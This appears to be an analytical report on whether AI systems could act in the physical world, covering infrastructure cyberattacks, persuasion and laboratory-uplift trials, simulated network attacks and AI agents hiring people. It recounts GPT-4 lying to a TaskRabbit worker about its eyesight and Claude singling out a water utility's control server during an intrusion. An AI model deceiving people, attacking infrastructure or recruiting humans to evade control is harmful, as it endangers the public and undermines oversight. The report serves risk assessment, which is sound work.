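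Polish officials have given conflicting accounts of the danger. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The minister's figure is similar to the number of customers at the heating plant, so the serious risk was probably half a million people losing heat in freezing weather rather than a blackout.

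The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about seven in the morning. Half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers remained in the network until after ten. Even so, the outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

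In 2017, malware known as Triton infected the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which are meant to stop the plant before an accident. That August, the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The security company FireEye, which investigated, thought the attackers had accidentally triggered the shutdown while developing a way to cause physical damage. Nobody was injured, but a plant whose safety system has been disabled may explode or release poisonous gas when something else goes wrong. Triton is stronger evidence that some attackers intend to cause physical damage than that they are able to.

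### How operators recovered

Operators usually restored service by bypassing the computers. In Ukraine in 2015, workers had to restore the substations in person, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, published by the NATO-affiliated centre CCDCOE. In July 2026, attackers disrupted the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and Michigan later disclosed nine more. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running under manual control.

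An attack that stops water equipment does not necessarily cut off the water supply. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 residents, workers noticed that a well had stopped, isolated the faulty system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, the mayor told CBS News (*U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). The town's water tower usually holds about two days' supply, so the attackers would have had to keep the pump off for about that long before residents ran out of water.

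NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. Officials suspect Iran but have not formally blamed it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that attackers also kept a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days in the same six months.

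Manual operation limits damage only if the plant has valves and switches that can be worked by hand, staff who know how to work them, and enough time to act. A full water tower provides that time, but a chemical reaction may not. The machinery must also be intact. An engineer can close a breaker that a hacker has opened, but nobody can run a burst compressor. The worst losses in these cases therefore came from destroyed equipment, where recovery meant finding spare parts.

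These conditions also bear on the switch-off claim. Cutting off the attacker's computer would not have restored power in Ukraine or replaced any centrifuges. Operators ended the effects at the affected sites, and they could do so without knowing who or what had caused them. This is reassuring for cases where nobody can find the AI responsible, at least when workers can reverse the damage.

Manual operation may also become harder, because operators save money by leaving sites unstaffed and controlling them remotely. The Polish wind and solar farms, for example, were connected to the grid through normally unstaffed substations. A company can easily send someone to one such site, but it may no longer have enough workers to visit hundreds on the same day.

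### Two shutdowns that no attacker ordered

In May 2021 criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company's pipeline carried around 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Managers feared that the infection might spread to the pipeline's controls, so they shut it down, and it did not restart for five days. Colonial ran one section by hand while local stocks lasted. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because worried drivers stocked up. Colonial paid the criminals about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half of it.

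No malicious command reached a pump or a valve. On the interventionist account of causation, the ransomware still caused the shortage, because the fuel would have kept moving without it. The rest of the causal chain consisted of managers and drivers reacting sensibly, or at least predictably, to what they knew. A program can therefore have a large physical effect by making people distrust their equipment. The size of the effect depends on how cautious those people are, and an attacker can't control that precisely or easily stop them from changing their minds.

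On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days. The update was an accident rather than an attack, and it didn't damage aircraft or operating theatres, but it caused the widest disruption of all the cases here.

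CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Many of those needed a technician to work on them in person. This slowed the recovery, the reverse of what happened in Braham, because there were millions of machines and far fewer technicians. The update spread quickly because customers had given CrowdStrike permission to change their computers, whereas an outsider would have had to break into CrowdStrike or into each customer separately. A trusted supplier's mistake is therefore a good guide to how much damage a compromised supplier could do, though a poor one to how easily anyone could compromise a supplier.

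### Skill and preparation

The attackers generally spent much longer on these attacks than the effects lasted. In Ukraine, they began studying the electricity companies' systems about six months before the 2015 attack, according to Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. The resulting blackout lasted several hours. The attackers who cut off Lviv's heating may have entered the company's network nine months earlier. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruders explored for eleven days. At the larger one, investigators found suspicious activity going back to March, nine months before the attack, which failed. The Triton attackers had probably been inside the Saudi company's network since 2014.

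Stuxnet took even longer. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, about two years before the centrifuges broke, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Symantec, which analysed the worm, estimated that it took five to ten core developers six months, plus managers and testers. There are few figures for how many people worked on the other attacks. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included both attacks on the Ukrainian grid, but an indictment lists only the people prosecutors can identify.

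In terms of the previous section's model, these attacks took many steps, each with a small chance of detection. Months of access gave the attackers time to correct mistakes. The Polish intrusions also suggest that detection helps little unless somebody acts on it, since the larger plant's systems had recorded signs of trouble long before December.

Getting into a network is often easier than damaging the equipment connected to it. Help Net Security, reporting on a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky, argues that few attackers know enough about the machinery. Anyone can learn to send a command to a controller, but knowing which command will ruin a compressor takes a refrigeration engineer's expertise. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, illustrates this lack of knowledge. Its developer had finished the code that spread it but not the code that would have operated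 the equipment, and a mistake made the malware delete itself before it did anything.

Attackers may have done little damage so far partly by choice and partly for lack of skill. The analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that criminal groups want money and have little interest in hurting people, and that governments probably hold back because their targets could retaliate. If so, the best attackers could do more damage than past attacks have shown. An attacker who feared neither prison nor retaliation, whether a person or a program, would have fewer reasons to stop at a blackout of a few hours.

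### The cases nobody counts

All these conclusions rest on attacks that someone noticed, recognised as attacks and chose to disclose. Each condition excludes some cases, and these exclusions do not all bias the conclusions in the same direction.

Public reports leave out most failed attacks, which makes attackers look more reliable than they are. Intruders who give up are rarely reported, and victims who stop an attack have little reason to announce it. The ZionSiphon malware is publicly known only because researchers happened to obtain a copy.

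Other cases are missing because they looked like accidents, which makes attacks seem rarer than they are. The operators of the smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor doing maintenance, and they reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day. Without those attacks, the turbine's shutdown might still be blamed on the contractor. The Saudi plant hit by Triton also had an earlier shutdown, in June 2017, which staff attributed to faulty equipment.

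A third group consists of secret attacks. In 2026 the research group SentinelLabs described fast16, a sabotage program whose main parts date from 2005. According to Help Net Security, it falsified the results of engineering simulations, some of them apparently relevant to nuclear weapons, so that engineers would trust wrong numbers, and it did not act on machinery directly. It stayed out of public view for about two decades, and nobody has shown whether it changed anything engineers built. Lists of known attacks will tend to omit successful sabotage of this kind because the victim blames the design.

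The unknown cases could change estimates of how common attacks are or how often they succeed. These cases are less likely to include a catastrophe, because a month-long power outage in a city would be hard to hide, whatever the government said about its cause.

### Whether AI has taken part

As of October 2026, no one has published a well-documented case in which an AI agent damaged or stopped industrial equipment in a real attack. No one has publicly attributed the American water outages or the British plant shutdown to AI either.

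The closest case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an unidentified attacker who used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse what it collected. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network as instructed, Claude identified a server linked to the control systems and singled it out as an important target. It tried to log in but failed. Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the equipment that runs the water supply.

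The model chose a target that its user had apparently not thought of, so it did more than answer questions. The attack was still not autonomous, because a person set the goals and kept directing the work. Dragos says it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own, and that current models bring no new industrial techniques. These statements are more credible because the company sells protection for industrial systems and would profit from alarm. The AI did speed up the work and supply some of the industrial knowledge that the attacker lacked. If a lack of that knowledge is the main thing limiting attackers, a model that provides it could matter a great deal even if it invents no new techniques.

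In August 2026 the NSA (2026) and other US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which run equipment in factories, power stations and waterworks. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. A person running an AI-written script also differs from an AI agent carrying out an attack. Help Net Security reports that models have gone further in the laboratory, taking control of a robotic arm on a test network with a human approving each physical action.

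Investigators might not recognise an AI's involvement in an attack. They know about Claude's part in Monterrey because the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. A victim's equipment normally records that a command arrived, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. In Poland, the attackers erased most of those records.

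## Controlled experiments with people, laboratories and simulated networks

Experimenters assign the model's steps beforehand, so they know which ones it carried out, and they can run the same task without the model for comparison. But the conditions are less realistic, because participants have volunteered, the equipment is ready to use, and usually nobody is trying to stop the program.

### Persuading strangers by text

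In 2023, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. It claimed to have poor eyesight. However, the researchers had pointed it to TaskRabbit and operated the browser for it, and a single case is weak evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

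In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change caused by conversation alone.

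They went to some trouble to find good human opponents, and all but the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
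| 19 professional canvassers, who ask strangers for donations | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of topics, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be chance. No individual did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

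The models won largely by writing more. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing which partners had made false claims.

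This makes the result less mysterious, and somewhat less alarming, than "AI beats world champions" suggests. The advantage depends on a person reading long messages, and would probably mostly disappear with a courier who glances at a phone between deliveries.

The fourth experiment measured an action, which matters more to this question than an opinion does. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers recruited from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers brought in an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More of the people who talked to the model gave something, and those who did gave larger amounts.

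Still, the participants had only just received these pennies and could give them away with a click. Nobody had to leave the house, break a rule or trust a stranger with anything. The experiment is some evidence that text from a stranger can change what people do as well as what they think, but it doesn't show that a model could get someone to collect a key from an office across town.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. Fading hardly matters if a task can be done the same day, but it matters much more if the task requires a person's help for a year, though the program could keep talking to that person.

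These experiments do not answer Lee's objection that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, because every conversation was in writing and between strangers. The participants had also signed up to talk and were paid about £12 an hour, whereas a real target may never reply to the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues also write that identity checks on messaging platforms may keep a persuasive model from reaching its targets.

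The model often failed to persuade even the people who did talk to it. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, against 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. If the same 48% applied to requests for help, which is a generous assumption, and each person decided independently, a plan that needed five particular people would work about 3% of the time (0.48⁵), while one that needed any one of the five would work about 96% of the time (1 − 0.52⁵). A program that can approach anybody is therefore much more likely to succeed than one that has to persuade one particular person.

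### Guiding a beginner's hands

A persuaded helper may still be unable to do the job. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, in what they describe as the largest trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble work with both beneficial and dangerous uses.

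Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet, including videos, but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Staff gave everyone a safety course, a four-hour lesson in using language models, and a list of goals, but did not explain the equipment or say which materials to use. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

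Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

It would be a mistake to read this as proof that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the work turned out to be far harder than that. With so few successes in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Their other measures lean towards a modest benefit:

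- In one core task 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got there about six days sooner.
- The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the AI group's chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight handicap, to 2.62.

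The researchers ran the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

In one task, people with AI sent in their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials, apparently because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

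### Why a good persuader can be a poor instructor

It looks odd that models out-argued world champions but did little to help students at a laboratory bench. The persuasion experiments ran later and included newer models, but the two tasks also require text to do different things.

In a conversation, the person only has to read the model's text, and their reply lets the model adjust its next message. In a laboratory, the person has to turn the text into movements, and the model receives only what they notice and report. A beginner may not notice that a sample looks wrong, or may not think it worth mentioning. The participants could have sent photographs, but 40% of those with AI never did. Some of an experienced technician's knowledge is also hard to put into words, which may be why people preferred to watch somebody do the task.

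Errors also affect persuasion and laboratory work differently. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so a model that made many claims could still persuade people even if some were wrong. In a laboratory, a single wrong material can spoil a week's work, however well the model argues for using it.

The trial is some evidence that willing people and good written advice may not be enough for delicate work. This is relevant to Ajeya Cotra's milestone in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces sustain a population of AIs. The trial did not test her scenario, because the students chose when to ask for help and typed their questions, whereas a model would watch and talk to her workers throughout.

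The trial is also dated. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so 5.2% is a poor guide to what a beginner could do now. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. However, they made the work easier than it would be elsewhere by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting people practise the tasks separately.

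Instead of training a beginner, an AI could pay an experienced technician to do skilled work. The technician would need less help, but would also be much better able to work out what the job was for.

### Giving the work to laboratory machines

Suitable machines can take over the physical work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way of making one protein. GPT-5 proposed a batch of experiments, the laboratory's machines carried them out and sent back measurements, and GPT-5 used those to propose the next batch.

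According to R&D World, this went on for six months and 36,000 experiments and brought the cost down to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a paper from the two companies, reports a cost 40% below the previous best and a 27% higher yield. The Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026) gives the earlier cost as $698. An AI writes this news site's articles, so its figures need checking, but this one is consistent with the paper's 40%, since a fall from $698 to $422 is 39.5%.

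The main comparison is with earlier results, not with human scientists using the same machines, so it doesn't separate GPT-5's contribution from the benefit of running about 200 experiments a day. A human team or an ordinary optimisation program might have found part of the saving with as many attempts. The protein is also a standard test case, and methods that make it cheaply may not work as well for other proteins.

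R&D World describes human intervention as minimal, and The Machine Herald gives that intervention as one reason to discount the companies' headline claim. Even a little human help matters when judging whether a program can affect the physical world through the internet. People had also designed and built the laboratory, and its machines use up materials that must be physically delivered.

This result partly supports Lee's argument that intelligence cannot replace physical tests, since GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of them to find a cheaper process. But his argument relies on tests being slow, and here a model got through them faster than any technician could by hand.

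Automation also leaves fewer people to notice something wrong with an experiment. A technician can ask what a strange experiment is for, but when software passes designs straight to the laboratory's machines, more depends on the owner's rules for screening orders. The owner can still refuse a customer or disconnect the model, and doing so once would end all 200 experiments a day.

### Operating a robot dog

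Ginkgo's machines were built for precise laboratory work, so GPT-5 never had to steer an arm. A robot that moves around a room is a harder test. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight employees, none a robotics expert, tried to make a commercially available four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four without it.

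The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then connected their own computers and wrote software to drive it, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball on its own. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot's sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint.

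The team without Claude did some things faster, including writing a program to drive the robot, though their program was more awkward to use. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The experiment had only four people on each team and lasted one day, so it can show that Claude helped but little about how much. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

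One accident that day is relevant to the switch-off claim. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, and the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. Shutting down Claude would not have stopped the robot, because the instruction was already on it.

Before the 2025 event, the organisers checked whether the Claude model of the time, Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the tasks to a newer model, Opus 4.7, in three trials for *Project Fetch*, a follow-up published in June. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task.

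The four tasks that everyone completed had taken the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 took nine minutes and 35 seconds. It was at least ten times faster on every task in the comparison that either team had finished. Anthropic was testing its own product against people new to robotics, which makes its speed advantage look larger. The improvement over the earlier model is harder to dismiss, because within a year Claude went from failing to connect to the robot to connecting routinely.

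Opus 4.7 could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but not with enough control to get it there. People using a hand controller had managed this after some practice by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. One researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and supporting software, which is plausible but untested.

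Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. This experiment modestly supports their view, because the same robot did more with better software. It also shows that handling objects is proving harder for the software than connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 wrote a working connection to an unfamiliar machine in minutes but then could not nudge a beach ball, one of the easier objects for a robot to handle.

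### Attacking simulated networks

Computer networks suit a language model much better, since both the commands and the results are text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

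AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18, just over halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

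A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

If the difference was not luck, the underlying improvement may have been quite small. If every step is equally hard and independent, as in the earlier formula, a program that gets each step right 96.3% of the time completes all 32 steps in 30% of attempts. Raising the per-step rate by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, doubles the success rate to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrations.

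AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control technology of a kind used in power plants and factories, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability with industrial ones. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

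These attacks are cheap to attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run at roughly $85 for two Claude Opus models and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 got about as far into The Last Ones as a leading closed model from seven months earlier, but did not complete it.

All these results come from tests under easier conditions than an attacker would face at a well-run company. AISI had already given the model access to the network and planted weaknesses for it to find. Nobody was watching for intruders, there was no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but cannot tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

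Because AISI's simulations had no alarms, they in effect set *d*, the chance of a permanent shutdown after a failure, to zero in the earlier model of a plan with many steps. A program that succeeds in 30% of attempts will then eventually succeed. If defenders stop it for good after half of its failures, its overall chance of success falls to 46%, and if they do so after 90% of its failures, it falls to 32%. Defenders would probably also make each attempt less likely to work, which would lower these figures further.

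Cooling Tower also did not put real machinery at risk. A simulated plant behaves only as programmed, so it may lack quirks that a real compressor has. Intruders in the real industrial attacks often lacked this knowledge of the equipment, and the more successful ones spent months acquiring it.

Results from newer models partly address the objection about weak targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, states that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This is OpenAI's own assessment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, adds some outside evidence, although Irregular worked with OpenAI on it. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Finding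 a way into a well-protected system is still only part of an attack, and the defenders of a real network may change its protections while the attack is under way.

### Where people were still needed

| Experiment | What the AI did by itself | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Held the whole conversation | Recruited and paid participants, set the goal, made the donation |
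| Beginners in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | Answered questions | Decided what to ask and did all the handwork |
| Automated laboratory (R&D World) | Designed experiments and interpreted the results | Built the laboratory and occasionally intervened |
| Robot dog in 2026 (Ilie and colleagues) | Connected to the sensors, wrote the driving software, located the ball | Plugged in the laptop, approved commands, programmed a successful fetch |
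| Simulated networks (AISI) | Carried out complete attacks in some attempts | Built the targets and provided access |

The AI did best at tasks that consisted of exchanging text with a person or a computer. It also did well with physical equipment that accepts written instructions and handles the fine movements itself, as Ginkgo's machines do. It did worst when something had to respond from moment to moment to an object that kept moving, or when a beginner had to carry out unfamiliar work by hand.

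The human help required very different levels of skill. Anyone can plug a laptop into a robot, and a program might get someone to do it by asking politely or paying a few pounds. Eight weeks of delicate laboratory work is harder to obtain, because the person must be skilled as well as willing. The need for skilled work therefore supports the bottleneck claim more strongly than the mere fact that a human was involved.

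None of these experiments combined these steps. No model persuaded a stranger to plug in the laptop and then operated the robot, and none broke into a network to place an order with an automated laboratory. The experimenters also chose every goal and arranged access beforehand, so the models never had to find a willing stranger, pay one, or deal with one who took the money without doing the work.

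## AI agents observed hiring and organising people

In 2026 AI agents began hiring people outside the laboratory, some through a website built for that purpose and some as managers of real shops. These cases include the steps the experiments left out, from finding a willing stranger to checking that the job was done. They are harder to interpret than the experiments, because nobody ran a comparison without the agent and many of the people involved wanted publicity.

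### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website where software can hire people for jobs it cannot do itself. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built it in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers create profiles listing their skills, location and hourly rate.

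An agent can connect through an API (a set of web addresses where one program accepts requests from another) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to language models. As with the kettle order, the model only outputs a request, and other software sends it. Liteplo's add-on *rentahuman.ai* gives an agent tools to search for people by skill, post jobs and start conversations.

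The agent can book somebody directly or post a public listing, called a bounty on the site, that gives the task, the price and the number of workers wanted. Workers apply, and the agent picks one and messages them instructions. The site holds the money in escrow until the job is complete, and the worker often has to send proof such as a photograph. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers receive stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. Early jobs included collecting a registered package from a post office and, for $100, holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it.

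Somebody must first give the agent a wallet or a card, and can stop the hiring by taking it away.

The company's user numbers are large, but nobody outside it has verified them. In its first days it claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's figure as 776,000 sign-ups in July, and RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page. Creating a profile takes very little effort and doesn't show that the person would turn up for a job. Within a week of the launch, Futurism found that the board meant for agents to post jobs was overrun with people advertising for work.

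### The February audit

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Requesters offered a median of $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about a million dollars each, though actual payments may have differed.

The site gives each poster an identifier that shows how the listing arrived. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the API and MCP programmatic channels, and together these account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

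A programmatic post need not come from an autonomous AI. A person can write twenty job adverts and upload them with a short script. An MCP connection may belong to a chatbot whose user told it what to post and approved the wording. The count can also miss some agents, since an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person using the website.

Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Software almost certainly submitted those, but a person with a script would leave the same trace. Some listings from another poster told workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, an address that on any computer refers to that computer itself. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that software both posted the jobs and collected the answers. It does suggest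 careless automation, but a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the answer to their own machine, and the poster would never have received it. (Other listings gave addresses that could have worked.)

The paper also seriously misstates how many jobs found workers. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) were filled or partly filled, but their own table shows 168 still open and another 50 cancelled. Of the rest, requesters had assigned 39, marked 37 as completed and partly filled nine.

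At most 85 listings, or 28%, had any places filled. The figure of 295 probably counts filled places rather than listings, because one listing can offer hundreds of places and nine listings account for 194 of the 295. If so, 2.4% of the 12,049 places offered were filled. Another table in the paper gives the share as 0.8%, which would be about 96 places.

"Completed" is also an unreliable label, since 35 of the 37 completed listings recorded no filled place. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters get free work by having applicants do the task as part of the application and then closing the listing. One of the two researchers tested this by following an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and sending a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid. That is one case, and a requester who was trying out the site or lost interest would leave the same record.

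Recruiting applicants was evidently easy. The typical listing drew 29 applications, although many of those people may have done little more than click a button. In February, agents with money and a real use for a worker seem to have been scarcer than workers, so the low number of filled places is poor evidence of what a well-funded agent with a definite purpose could do.

Two people also judged whether each listing posed a security risk. Their six categories of abuse add up to 35 listings, though elsewhere the paper counts 51. Most of these jobs were ordinary internet fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk or standing in for somebody at job interviews. Twelve involved gathering information. One asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them, which is alarming whoever posted it. Seven others asked workers to phone a public library and report back, and may have been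 harmless attempts to keep a directory up to date.

Even 51 listings would be about 17% of the total. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people. The studies probably defined abuse differently, but the comparison gives no reason to think that agents post worse jobs than humans do.

### The May audit

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set of listings from 31 May. It collected 981 and kept 779 after removing promotions, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything. Of the 981, 980 came from RentAHuman, one came from a rival site and none came from the other rival site searched, so the evidence is mostly about one company.

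Human coders found that 378 of the 779 listings (48.5%) asked for physical action. In the February audit, 91.7% of listings allowed remote work, but remote work can include physical action, such as photographing one's own street, when the worker doesn't have to go somewhere the requester chose. The two audits were also three months apart, so the listings may have changed.

Of the 779 listings, 404 had already been cancelled when YeckehZaare collected them. He treats these as requests and draws no conclusion about whether the work failed, because a requester might cancel after changing their mind, finding somebody elsewhere, or running a test.

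The site's records linked 72 listings to an agent or bot. Of those, 75.0% were requests for physical action, compared with 44.7% of the 676 listings labelled as human. One would expect this difference if agents mainly hire people for tasks software cannot do. But the 72 listings appeared under only 20 names, and half were under one name. The labels come from users or the platform and don't show who designed the job. YeckehZaare calls the pattern a hypothesis, which seems right.

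Both audits count requests, not completed acts. In February an account named "Claude" offered $10 for geotagged photographs of a glacier, but the study does not show that anyone took any.

### What happened when people took the jobs

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire on the site for two days and earned nothing. He started at $20 an hour, below the default of $50, and heard from nobody, according to Futurism. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he had no better luck at $5. He then applied for jobs. One poster offered $10 to listen to a podcast and write about it, but never replied. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

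This was one reporter's experience in the site's early weeks, so it is weak evidence of how often workers get paid. It does suggest that there was less demand for workers than the company's publicity implied, and that some of the jobs were advertising. The start-up that had an AI send flowers to Anthropic, for example, presumably hoped that people would talk about it.

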